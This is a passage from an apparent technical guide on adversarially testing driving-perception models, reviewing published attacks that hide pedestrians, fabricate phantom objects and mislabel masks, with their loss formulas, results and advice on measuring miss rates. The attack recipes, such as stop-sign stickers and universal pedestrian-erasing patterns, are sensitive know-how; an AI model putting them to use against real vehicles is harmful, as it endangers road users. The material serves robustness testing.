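A faint pattern over the whole image can do even more damage. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) changed each colour value by at most 8 and lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 0.97 in ten steps. Random noise of the same size left it at 39.9. Their loss has no term for the detections and only pushes the attention at the objects' positions away from its normal pattern. Spreading the attention evenly, reversing its order and shuffling it each lowered DETR's mAP below 3. The attack is a severe test of the model, but mAP is a poor measure of missed objects because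 it also falls when boxes are misplaced or have the wrong class. To get a miss rate, a tester has to rerun such an attack and count the missed objects.

These results also depend on the model's design. According to *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024), perturbations computed on one DETR variant transfer well to other variants but poorly to Faster R-CNN. If the car uses a transformer, testing it with perturbations computed on an older convolutional model will probably understate its miss rate.

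### Removing pedestrians from a street scene

Metzen, Mummadi and colleagues gave an early demonstration on segmentation in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017). They looked for a single pattern that, when added to any street image, would remove pedestrians from the output and leave the rest unchanged, so that a person monitoring the system would notice nothing.

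Their target was the model's own output on the unperturbed image, with each pedestrian pixel changed to the class of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. This fills a pedestrian's outline with the surrounding road, pavement or building, and it requires no annotation. Bär and colleagues later used the same kind of target.

The perturbation had to reduce the loss between the model's output and this target. Pedestrians cover few pixels, so an ordinary average would mostly reward leaving the background unchanged. Metzen and colleagues therefore weighted the two groups of pixels:

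$$J_\omega = \frac{1}{|I|}\left(\omega \sum_{\text{pedestrian pixels}} J_{\text{cls}} + (1-\omega) \sum_{\text{other pixels}} J_{\text{cls}}\right)$$

Here |I| is the number of pixels and J<sub>cls</sub> is the loss at one pixel, which is small when the model gives the target class a high probability. They set ω to 0.9999, so that a pedestrian pixel counted 9,999 times as much as any other. They also set the loss to zero wherever the model already gave the target class more than 75% confidence, so that the small perturbation they allowed would not be used to make the model more certain about those pixels.

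The model was FCN-8s, a convolutional network with a mean IoU of 64.8% on Cityscapes images reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels. Metzen and colleagues computed the pattern in 60 steps, using the gradient averaged over the 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians. They built it from one square tile repeated across the image to keep it from fitting the training images too closely. They then added it to validation images that they had not used to make it.

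| Largest change to a colour value | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 87% |

At a limit of 10, reportedly visible only on closer inspection, the pattern hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels. It hid 100% on the training images, so the remaining failures came from images unlike those used to fit it. With the unweighted loss, it hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels but preserved 96% of the other pixels.

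The rest of the scene looked plausible at a glance, but parts of it had changed. A change in 14% of the other pixels affects roughly 70,000 pixels in an image of this size. Metzen and colleagues thought that a person who looked closely would probably become suspicious because the output was patchy.

The success rate counts pixels, so it does not show how many pedestrians were missed. Suppose the clean output contains one near pedestrian of 9,200 pixels and four distant ones of 200 pixels each. If only the near pedestrian vanishes, the pattern has hidden 92% of the pixels but one pedestrian in five. If every pedestrian loses 92% of their pixels, the success rate is the same, but all five count as missed because no remaining mask reaches an IoU of 0.5. The rate also uses the clean output, not the ground truth, as its reference.

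The same pattern hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels in CamVid, another set of street images, without any refitting. Transfer to another network was weaker. Metzen and colleagues tested this with a different universal pattern, which makes FCN-8s output the same fixed street scene for every image. On PSPNet, it lowered the IoU with the ground truth from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the IoU with that scene was only 9.5%. An attacker who does not know the model may therefore find it much easier to scramble a scene than to remove only the pedestrians.

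### What later work changed

Metzen and colleagues assumed that an attacker could alter the digital image directly, and left open whether physical attacks would work. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) cites later work by other researchers showing that a semi-transparent sticker on the camera lens adds much the same pattern to every frame. The 92% figure is for an undefended model. Mummadi and colleagues also trained segmentation models on perturbed images, which increased robustness to universal perturbations about fivefold and reduced accuracy on clean images by no more than 5%. The patterns that still worked were clearly visible.

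When Bär and colleagues removed pedestrians from ICNet's output, they demonstrated the result on example images and did not measure how often it works.

Yan and Yin describe transformers as now the mainstream choice for segmentation in automated driving, and their robustness as an open problem. A result from *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) shows that a test with too few attack steps can overstate that robustness. After 20 steps, Mask2Former, a successor to MaskFormer, seemed slightly more robust than the other models. After 40 steps with perturbations limited to 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, its mean IoU was 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for SegFormer, another transformer model. Mask2Former had seemed more robust only because it took more steps to attack. A tester should therefore keep adding steps until the miss rate stops rising, and report the number of steps with the rate.

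### The stop sign that disappeared

The best-known early evidence on physical objects comes from detectors rather than segmentation models. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) altered a stop sign so that YOLO v2, a fast detector of the time, would not detect it. In one version, they covered the whole sign with a printed poster. In the other, they covered parts of it with two stickers.

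YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. It detects the stop sign if even one of these boxes has a high enough stop-sign probability. The attack therefore uses the highest stop-sign probability in any box as its loss, and minimizes it until it falls below the confidence threshold. Eykholt and colleagues averaged this loss over many simulated positions and rotations of the sign so that the attack would keep working as the camera moved.

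They then filmed the sign while approaching it from 30 feet (about 9 metres) until it left the frame. They also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, which had not been used to design the patterns.

| Frames without a detected stop sign | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
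| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The columns are not directly comparable because the two models had different confidence thresholds, 0.1 for YOLO v2 and 0.8 for Faster R-CNN, and a higher threshold makes misses more likely. Even so, Faster R-CNN found the sign with the stickers in about four out of five outdoor frames, which suggests that the sticker version transferred poorly.

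The study gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so a tester can't tell how many of these misses the perturbation caused. An ordinary stop sign a few metres away should be easy to detect, though. The frames also come from videos a few seconds long, so the 215 frames amount to far fewer than 215 independent trials.

The distances filmed were also short. Feifel and colleagues' estimate for emergency braking at 30 km/h was about 22 metres, more than twice the longest distance filmed. The study therefore doesn't show whether a car would detect the sign while it still had room to brake comfortably. The attack might fail at greater distances, because Eykholt and colleagues found that poor light, distance and sharp angles can blur the pattern's details. They tested only the detector, so their results don't show whether missing the sign changes what a car does.

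The same paper reports a preliminary "creation attack", in which stickers on an office wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 detect stop signs that were not there. The loss first raised the model's confidence that a box held some object, then the probability that the object was a stop sign. With the camera within 10 feet, the model detected phantom signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The results varied with the stickers' size, their surroundings and the camera's movement, possibly because Eykholt and colleagues had spent less effort on this attack.

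### One object or all of them

An attack can aim to hide one pedestrian or everyone in the image, and the success measure must match that aim. Nguyen and colleagues describe one study that counted an attack as successful only if it suppressed every box in the image. Another study reported the share of images with at least one remaining detection and the average number of detections per image.

Suppose a model finds all five pedestrians in each of 100 clean images, and a perturbation then hides only the pedestrian nearest the car in every image. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the perturbation's success rate is 0%. The average number of detections per image falls from five to four, and the miss rate is 20%. None of these measures reflects that the missed pedestrian is always the one nearest the car.

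For a driving system, a better measure is the fraction of objects found in the clean output that are missed after the perturbation. The tester should also attack important objects one at a time. When the loss covers every pedestrian, one small perturbation has to hide them all, so a pedestrian who is still found under that attack may be missed under one aimed at them alone.

### Frames and sequences

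A per-frame miss rate does not distinguish isolated misses from consecutive ones. Suppose a camera records 20 frames a second while the car drives towards a pedestrian at 30 km/h for two seconds. One model misses the pedestrian in every second frame, and another misses the pedestrian in the first 20 frames, then detects them in the rest. Both models miss the pedestrian in 50% of the frames, but with the second model the car travels 8.3 metres before the first detection.

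Frames are also not independent. If they were, a miss rate of 72.5% would give only a 4% chance of ten misses in a row. In a real approach, neighbouring frames look almost the same, so long runs of misses are much more likely. Eykholt and colleagues noticed such clustering in their sticker tests, where many of the detections came when the sign was already partly out of the picture. The miss rate during the approach itself was therefore probably higher than the overall figure.

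For each sequence, the tester should record the longest run of misses and the distance at which the model first finds the object. The perturbation should stay the same in every frame, as a patch or a universal pattern would. Computing a new perturbation for each frame would give a higher but less realistic miss rate.

### Distance bands

Perturbations can usually make a model miss distant objects more easily than near ones. When Nguyen and colleagues tested perturbations computed on other models, the mAP of older detectors fell 10 to 20 points more on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels than on larger ones. The gap was smaller for newer detectors. Street images can also contain many more distant pedestrians than near ones, so an average over all distances mostly reflects pedestrians the car has plenty of time to detect later.

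The invented example below compares two perturbations using 200 pedestrians, all of whom the model detected in the clean images. The nearest distance band ends at 22 metres, the distance that Feifel and colleagues calculated.

| Distance | Found in clean output | Newly missed under perturbation A | Newly missed under perturbation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 22 m | 20 | 1 (5%) | 12 (60%) |
| 22 to 50 m | 60 | 12 (20%) | 9 (15%) |
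| Over 50 m | 120 | 47 (39%) | 39 (33%) |
| All | 200 | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |

Perturbations A and B both produce an overall miss rate of 30%, but B hides 12 of the 20 pedestrians for whom the car would have to brake at once, while A hides one. A defence that restored 20 of the distant pedestrians under B would lower the overall miss rate to 20%, but the model would still miss the 12 who require immediate braking.

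The car's intended driving speed should determine where the nearest band ends, because a faster car needs more room to stop. If the images come without distances, the height of an upright pedestrian in pixels can be used instead, because with the same camera a pedestrian at twice the distance appears about half as tall. The nearest band also needs enough pedestrians to support a conclusion. If the model missed none of 20 independent cases, the true miss rate could still be almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

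## Testing for phantom objects

A phantom object appears in the final output, so a tester can see it without examining the model's intermediate results. Scoring it is harder, because there is no real object to compare it with.

### How background becomes an object

A detector examines far more places than there are objects, and it should classify almost all of them as background. A perturbation has to suppress every box that fits a cyclist well to hide the cyclist, but it needs to lift only one background box, or one empty slot in DETR, above the confidence threshold to create a phantom.

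To create a phantom object in semantic segmentation, a perturbation has to change the labels of a whole group of neighbouring pixels. Later software would probably discard a single road pixel labelled "pedestrian" as noise, but several thousand of them in a connected, upright blob look like a person. Perturbing a distant part of the image can also create such a blob.

An attacker can also fill the output with boxes that overlap too little for non-maximum suppression to delete them. Suppose two phantom cars have boxes of equal height that are 40 pixels wide, with centers 10 pixels apart horizontally. Their IoU is 0.6, so suppression with a threshold of 0.45 deletes the weaker one. If the perturbation shrinks both boxes to a width of 12 pixels, their IoU falls to 0.09 and both remain.

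### The TOG attacks

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks that hide, fabricate or mislabel objects. The three can be compared directly because they were run on the same detectors with the same perturbation limit. The same group revised the attacks' losses in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020). The results are for bounding boxes, and segmentation lacks an equivalent comparison.

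The revised attacks use the objectness loss, which in training teaches the model whether a box contains any object. The attacker computes this loss as if the image were empty. For YOLOv3, a fast detector that gives each candidate box i an objectness score C<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, it is:

$$L_{\text{obj}}(x, \varnothing) = -\sum_i \log(1 - C_i)$$

A box with a score of 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3. Lowering the loss therefore makes objects vanish, and raising it fabricates them. The two attacks differ only in one sign:

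$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left[x_t \mp \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{\text{obj}}(x_t, \varnothing)\right)\right]$$

The attack hides objects when the sign is minus and creates phantom objects when it is plus. Here α is the step size, and Π projects the image back within the perturbation limit after each step.

To mislabel objects, the attacker takes the model's clean detections, changes their classes and uses the result as the target. The boxes and objectness stay the same, so the attack relies on the class term of the loss. Chow and colleagues tried both the most likely wrong class and the least likely class as the target for each object.

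The attacks targeted five detectors on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and one detector on COCO. Two of the five were versions of YOLOv3 with different backbones (the part of the network that extracts image features). Two were versions of SSD, which, like YOLOv3, has no proposal stage, and the fifth was Faster R-CNN. Each attack took ten steps and changed colour values by at most about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives mAP in percent.

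| Detector and data | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, most likely class | Mislabelling, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), VOC | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet), VOC | 71.84 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD300, VOC | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
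| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), COCO | 54.16 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

Every attack worked, but mAP barely distinguishes them. On the first detector, mAP is 0.32 under vanishing, which leaves the output almost empty, and 0.25 under fabrication, which fills it with false objects. Fabrication lowers mAP because the phantoms have high confidence. If a correct box ranks behind 99 false ones, precision at that point is 1%. The number of detections separates the attacks better. It fell under vanishing and rose steeply under fabrication at every confidence threshold, and hardly changed under mislabelling.

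Chow and colleagues also define a success rate for each attack:

- Vanishing: the share of clean detections that no box in the perturbed output overlaps enough. The class doesn't matter, so a phantom car on top of a hidden cyclist makes the cyclist count as still detected.
- Fabrication: the share of images with more detections after the attack than before. One extra box counts as much as a thousand, and an image that loses two real objects and gains two phantoms doesn't count.
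- Mislabelling: the share of clean detections that keep their place and take the target class. With the least likely class as the target, this was below 80%, although nearly all objects lost their correct label.

The first version of the fabrication attack reversed the whole training loss, including the terms for box position and class, to push the output away from the clean detections. On the five combinations of detector and data that both papers cover, it reduced mAP to between 1.41% and 8.34%. The revised version, which used only the objectness term, reduced it to between 0.17% and 1.46%. The detectors' clean scores differ slightly between the papers, but the revised version produced the lower mAP in all five cases.

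The same attack can cause different types of error. An untargeted version of TOG produced false objects in three of four example images and made the detector miss both cats in the fourth. In another example, a perturbation computed to make SSD300 mislabel objects made SSD512 detect objects that weren't there. A tester should therefore classify errors from the output, not from the name of the attack.

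### Floods and output limits

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, flooded YOLO detectors with false cars to slow down duplicate removal. They computed one universal pattern from 1,500 driving images and tested it on 500 others. Its loss has three parts. The first applies to each candidate box that is still below the confidence threshold:

$$\ell = T_{\text{conf}} - C \cdot p_{\text{car}}$$

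With a threshold of 0.25, an objectness C of 0.4 and a car probability of 0.3, the first part of the loss is 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.13. Minimizing it raises the product of objectness and car probability until the box passes the threshold, and the attack then raises the scores of other boxes. The second part shrinks the boxes so that duplicate removal keeps more of them, and the third is meant to preserve the detections of real objects.

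The last part, preservation, conflicts with the other two. Without it, an average image had 19,200 candidates above the threshold, but the model detected only 18% of the objects it had found before. With some weight on preservation, an average image had 13,800 candidates and the model kept 56% of those objects. The flood of candidates thus caused misses as well as phantoms. Preservation also pushed the phantoms towards the sides of the image, where real objects are less common, so they may matter less to a car than the same number elsewhere would. Random noise of the same size did not produce a flood.

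A re-test of four flooding attacks showed that such figures depend heavily on the software's settings. *Latency NMS Attacks* concludes that the attacks have very limited practical effect on speed. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that the attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, and that two universal patterns failed when tested on a different driving dataset. The original studies had also let the detector output up to 30,000 objects, while the usual limit is 300.

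When the testers lowered the limit to 10, the number of detections per image fell from 152–300 to 6–8. Gu and colleagues point out that the count can't exceed the limit, so the fall does not show that the detector resisted the attack. It also does not show that the remaining detections were real. Suppose an image has six real objects with scores from 0.5 to 0.8 and 50 phantoms with scores above 0.8. A limit of 10 keeps ten phantoms and deletes all six real objects. A tester who uses such a limit should therefore count misses too.

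Detectors without duplicate removal can also produce floods of phantom objects. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacked YOLO26, YOLOv10 and RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR, and loaded the tracker with phantom detections instead. RT-DETR's 300 slots limit the number of phantoms but still allow hundreds. Gu and colleagues report that RT-DETR resisted flooding in sparse scenes but overloaded the tracker most in dense ones.

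### Placing one chosen phantom

A single phantom pedestrian is harder to notice than a flood of phantom objects, because it could be real. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to add one object of a chosen class. The attack uses a guide image that contains the object and finds which of the detector's internal features represent it. It then perturbs the test image until the detector's features at the same positions resemble those from the guide image.

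The test used 1,000 images from the driving dataset BDD100K, with a confidence threshold of 0.5. The perturbation could change each colour value by at most 16. The comparison method was a version of TOG adapted to raise both the objectness and the score of the chosen class.

| Success in adding a person | Adapted TOG | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3% | 86.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 0.1% | 100.0% |

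A model can therefore almost completely resist one method of placing a phantom but fail every time under another. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the adapted TOG failed on YOLOv5 because the objectness and class terms pulled the perturbation in different directions. TOG was not designed for this task, so its low score is weak evidence of how well the original attack works.

Lowering the limit on the perturbation from 16 to 8 cut the feature attack's average success against Faster R-CNN on COCO images from 42.1% to 8.0%, but its success against YOLOv5 was still 96.1% at 8. Universal versions of the attack, which reuse a single pattern for each detector, added a person in at least 99% of cases on 200 new driving images. The success rate doesn't measure whether the real objects are still detected, so a tester who repeats the attack would need to check that separately.

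### Adding a pedestrian to a segmentation output

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2022), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, worked on semantic segmentation directly. They trained a second network, the generator, to produce a perturbation for each image, changing colour values by at most 10. The targets were people and riders, and each attack had its own target output:

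- To hide a person, they gave each of the person's pixels the model's second most likely class.
- To add a person, they pasted a person-shaped mask from another source into the model's output.
- To replace a person, they removed the real one and pasted a false one elsewhere.

In all three cases, the other pixels were supposed to keep their labels. To encourage this, Chen and colleagues also trained the generator to segment the unperturbed image, assuming that both tasks need similar knowledge of the scene. Removing this second task lowered the share of person pixels hidden in Cityscapes from 75% to 63%.

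They report the manipulated rate, which is the share of targeted pixels that took the intended label, and the preserved rate, which is the share of other pixels that kept their original label. The table gives the rates in that order for FCN-8s, the network that Metzen and colleagues also attacked. Mapillary Vistas is another set of street images.

| Dataset | Hide a person | Add a person | Replace a person |
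|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 75% / 91% | 91% / 93% | 68% / 89% |
| BDD100K | 67% / 97% | 69% / 92% | 67% / 91% |
| Mapillary Vistas | 68% / 96% | 79% / 89% | 56% / 85% |

Adding a person was easier than hiding one on all three datasets, although only slightly on BDD100K. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a hidden person has to blend into the surroundings and a false one does not. Replacement was hardest. In their example, traces of the real people remained and three false people appeared, so a tester would record degraded masks as well as phantoms.

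A larger generator could probably achieve higher rates than these. The generator used here was 4% of the size of the model it attacked, and one about twice the model's size raised the manipulated rate for hiding people in Cityscapes from 75% to 96%. The rates are averages over pixels, so a manipulated rate of 69% could mean that every phantom has holes, or that most are complete and some never appear.

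A person or a consistency check might notice a scrambled output, but a phantom pedestrian is harder to notice because the road, buildings and cars are still where they should be, and pedestrians are common in such scenes. Comparing frames may not reveal the phantom either, because real pedestrians also appear suddenly from behind parked cars.

The outputs fell short of this ideal. Cityscapes images had 512 by 1024 pixels in this test, so a preserved rate of 93% means that roughly 38,000 other pixels changed, several times the area of a typical pedestrian. Chen and colleagues judged stealth by the pixel rates and example images, which do not show how often a person or an automatic check would notice the attack.

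### Recent work on segmentation

Attacks that fabricate objects are studied much less than attacks that hide them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on detectors and describes 16 designed to make objects vanish and three designed to fabricate them. Work from 2025 and 2026 on fabrication in segmentation is even scarcer. Recent studies more often remove objects. *ConSeg* (2025) makes models label cars as road, and *DarkSAM* (2024) uses one perturbation to prevent object segmentation by the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general model that draws masks without class labels.

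*Poisoning the Pixels* notes that earlier backdoor studies on segmentation concentrated on erasing objects, and it is the clearest recent exception. On BDD100K, its attack to make models label road as car succeeded in 96% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 91% to 94% for labeling cars as road. The trigger was a faint circle. Another version of the attack adds false masks to SAM's output.

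These results do not apply directly to perturbation tests, because the attacker first has to plant the trigger in the training data. They may not apply to pedestrians either. The attack used road and car because the model's features for those two classes are especially similar, and success at erasing objects ranged from 94% for cars to 1% for trains, with 75% for people. Testers will therefore have to measure how easily a current segmentation model reports a phantom pedestrian, for example by pasting person-shaped masks into the model's clean output and using the result as the target of a perturbation attack.

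### Why phantoms are hard to score

Suppose an image has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, of which 400,000 are road and 20,000 belong to real pedestrians. The model knows 19 classes, all of them present, and labels every pixel correctly. A perturbation then adds a phantom pedestrian, 40 pixels wide and 100 high, on the road. The IoU for pedestrians falls to 20,000 / 24,000, or 0.833, and the IoU for road falls to 0.99. The other 17 classes stay at 1:

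$$\text{mean IoU} = \frac{17 + 0.833 + 0.99}{19} = 0.991$$

The phantom could make the car brake for nothing, yet it costs less than one point of mean IoU. If the perturbation had instead turned 4,000 pixels of a real pedestrian into road, mean IoU would be 0.989, so the score hardly shows which error occurred. The effect of the phantom also depends on how the software averages:

| Scoring method | Clean | With the phantom |
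|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels labelled correctly | 100% | 99.6% |
| Mean IoU, image as described | 1 | 0.991 |
| Mean IoU, no real pedestrians in the image, "pedestrian" included once predicted | 1 | 0.947 |
| Mean IoU, no real pedestrians in the image, "pedestrian" left out | 1 | 0.999 |
| Mean IoU, pixels pooled over 500 such images, phantom in one of them | 1 | 0.99998 |
| Number of phantoms | 0 | 1 |

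The fourth row is the most misleading. Some software averages only over classes that occur in the ground truth, so it leaves out the phantom's class and counts only the small loss of road.

Counting phantoms avoids these problems, but the tester must define what counts as one object. If the same 4,000 pixels form 40 separate patches of 100 pixels, mean IoU is unchanged but the tester counts 40 phantoms. If the tester ignores patches smaller than 500 pixels, the count is zero. A phantom that touches a real pedestrian merges with that pedestrian in a semantic mask and adds nothing to the count. The tester should report the area of each new region along with the count, and inspect any real pedestrian's mask that has grown.

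For instance models, the count also depends on the confidence threshold. Four phantoms with scores of 0.92, 0.61, 0.34 and 0.28 all count at a threshold of 0.25, but only two count at 0.5 and one at 0.7. The studies above used different thresholds. *Phantom Sponges* used 0.25, the feature attack used 0.5, and the TOG tests used a default of 0.7 for Faster R-CNN. The *Phantom Sponges* loss stops raising a box's score once it passes 0.25, so a higher threshold might remove many of those phantoms, though an attacker who knew the new threshold could aim for it instead. The tester should set the attack's target to the threshold the car actually uses, and also save lower-scoring predictions to recount the phantoms at other thresholds.

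A phantom can be left out of the score if enough of it lies in an unlabelled region, even though the car still receives the whole phantom. If 2,400 of the phantom's 4,000 pixels lie where annotators gave no label, mean IoU ignores those pixels and counts only the other 1,600 as false. The panoptic rules of Kirillov and colleagues exclude the phantom entirely, because more than half of it lies in the unlabelled region.

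Comparing the perturbed output with the clean one reveals phantom objects even in pixels that annotators skipped, because the clean output covers those pixels too. The tester should then look at the image, since some new objects may be distant pedestrians whom both the annotators and the unperturbed model missed.

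## Testing for degraded and mislabelled masks

A model can find a pedestrian and still get the outline or the class wrong. Mild damage to the mask leaves the object counts unchanged, but severe damage makes one pedestrian count as both a false negative and a false positive.

### Forms of damage

The table shows seven forms for an invented pedestrian who fills a rectangle 40 pixels wide and 100 high. The signed area change is the mask's area minus the pedestrian's area, divided by the pedestrian's area.

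| Form | Perturbed mask | IoU | Signed area change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk | Loses 2 pixels on every side | 0.86 | −14% |
| Enlarged | Gains 2 pixels on every side | 0.87 | +14% |
| Shifted | Moves 10 pixels to the right | 0.60 | 0% |
| Ragged | Left and right edges alternate between 2 pixels too far in and 2 too far out | 0.90 | 0% |
| Split | Two masks with a 10-pixel gap at the waist | 0.45 each | −55% each |
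| Merged | One mask covers the pedestrian and an equally large neighbour | 0.50 | +100% |
| Wrong class | Exact outline, labelled "cyclist" | 1.00 if class is ignored | 0% |

If a match requires an IoU above 0.5, the split pedestrian counts as one missed object and two phantoms, and the merged pair counts as two missed objects and one phantom. A semantic model joins touching pedestrians even without a perturbation, so the tester should look for merging only where the clean output kept people apart.

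The model's design affects which form of error appears. In Mask R-CNN, a perturbation that narrows an object's box also cuts off its mask. In a semantic model, two classes often have similar probabilities at the pixels along an object's outline, so a weak perturbation may change the labels there before it changes those in the middle of the object.

### Mislabelled objects

Suppose a model finds all ten cyclists in a clean image. A perturbation then makes it label four of them as "pedestrian", with perfect outlines, and a fifth as "road". Matching class by class gives five false negatives for cyclists and four false positives for pedestrians, although the model still detects an obstacle in nine of the ten places.

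To separate mislabelled objects from missed ones, the tester can run the matching twice, once requiring the right class and once ignoring class. The four cyclists who match only when class is ignored are mislabelled, and the one who never matches is missed. The second run should include only obstacle classes. Otherwise, a cyclist-shaped region labelled as road could count as a match.

A perturbation can also relabel part of an object. If the left half of a cyclist is labelled "pedestrian", neither half has an IoU above 0.5 with the cyclist, and the tester counts a miss and one or two phantoms. Merging the road-user classes before matching restores the full outline.

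For surfaces such as road and sidewalk, the tester needs a confusion matrix, a table that shows how many pixels of each true class received each label. It distinguishes road labelled as sidewalk, which might stop the car, from sidewalk labelled as road.

### How an attack changes thousands of pixels

An attack on a segmentation model has to change many pixel labels with one perturbation. An early method comes from Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*:

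1. Choose a wrong class for each class in the image, for example "train" for every dog pixel.
2. Find the pixels that the model still labels correctly.
3. For those pixels only, compute the gradient that lowers the score of the correct class and raises the score of the chosen wrong one.
4. Scale the result so that no colour value changes by more than 0.5, and add it to the image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no correct pixels remain, or for at most 200 steps.

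Xie and colleagues perturbed 736 everyday photographs, which lowered the mean IoU of one convolutional network from 65.5% to 4.1%. Each perturbation took 54 steps on average to compute. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the finished perturbations, mean IoU stayed at 65.5%. Shuffling does not change the size of a perturbation, so the damage came from its pattern.

Many later attacks instead used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard many-step gradient attack, with the average cross-entropy over all pixels as the loss. For one pixel, cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true class. This loss keeps growing as p approaches zero, so the attack can raise the average by lowering p further at pixels the model already misclassifies.

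The gradient has the same problem. At each pixel, the gradient with respect to the true class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. This is 0.05 for a correct pixel with p = 0.95 and 0.95 for a wrong pixel with p = 0.05, which is 19 times as large. The attack adds up the gradients from all pixels before choosing a direction, so pixels that are already wrong can outweigh those it still has to change. This attack can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, as can a test with too few steps.

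*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies. MaskedPGD ignores pixels that are already wrong, much as the 2017 method did. SegPGD starts with only the correct pixels and gradually adds the wrong ones. This could help because an ignored pixel may become correct again as the perturbation changes. CosPGD weights each pixel according to how similar the model's original and perturbed outputs are at that pixel.

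### TsallisPGD

TsallisPGD replaces cross-entropy with a loss that has an adjustable parameter q:

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1 - p^{1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad \text{pull on the true class's score} = p^{1-q}(1-p)$$

As q approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At lower values, the extra factor shrinks the pull of pixels where p is small:

| Probability of the true class | Pull with cross-entropy | Pull with q = 0 | Pull with q = −2 |
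|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.043 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.105 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.0001 |

A pixel influences the attack most when p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0. No single value of q worked best everywhere, so the attack raises q steadily from −2 to 1. At first it gives the most weight to pixels that the model labels correctly and fairly confidently, and by the end it is an ordinary cross-entropy attack. Matyasko and colleagues chose this range from six candidates using separate validation images.

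Every attack ran for 300 steps. The table shows some of the resulting mean IoUs in percent. Training for the "hardened" models included perturbed images. The limits are on the 0-to-255 scale. ADE20K is a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes.

| Model and data | Limit | Clean | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | MaskedPGD | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 0.25 | 68.6 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
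| Hardened PSPNet, Cityscapes | 0.5 | 64.7 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 14.0 | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| Hardened PSPNet, Cityscapes | 1 | 64.7 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Hardened UPerNet, PASCAL VOC | 12 | 75.2 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| Hardened Segmenter, ADE20K | 12 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

TsallisPGD had the best average rank for mean IoU across 21 combinations of model, data and limit, at 1.57, followed by CosPGD at 2.57. But on the street images, it never had the lowest mean IoU outright. For a driving test, replacing plain cross-entropy matters much more than which of the newer attacks is used.

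Running more than one attack also helps. On the hardened PSPNet at a limit of 0.5, the best fixed value of q lowered mean IoU to 14.7%, and combining the results of several values lowered it to 12.4%.

An ordinary 8-bit image stores colour values as whole numbers, so it cannot hold a change of 0.25. A result with perturbations limited to 0.25 measures how sensitive the network is to its numerical input, but it does not show that someone could deliver the attack in an ordinary image file.

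### EroSeg

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, present EroSeg, which they designed mainly to produce training images. It begins with the correct pixels that are easiest to change:

1. Select correctly labelled pixels whose highest class probability is below 0.8. These often lie near outlines, in complex textures or on small objects.
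2. Raise the cross-entropy at those pixels, giving foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3.
3. Raise the threshold and repeat, so that the attack spreads to pixels about which the model is more confident.

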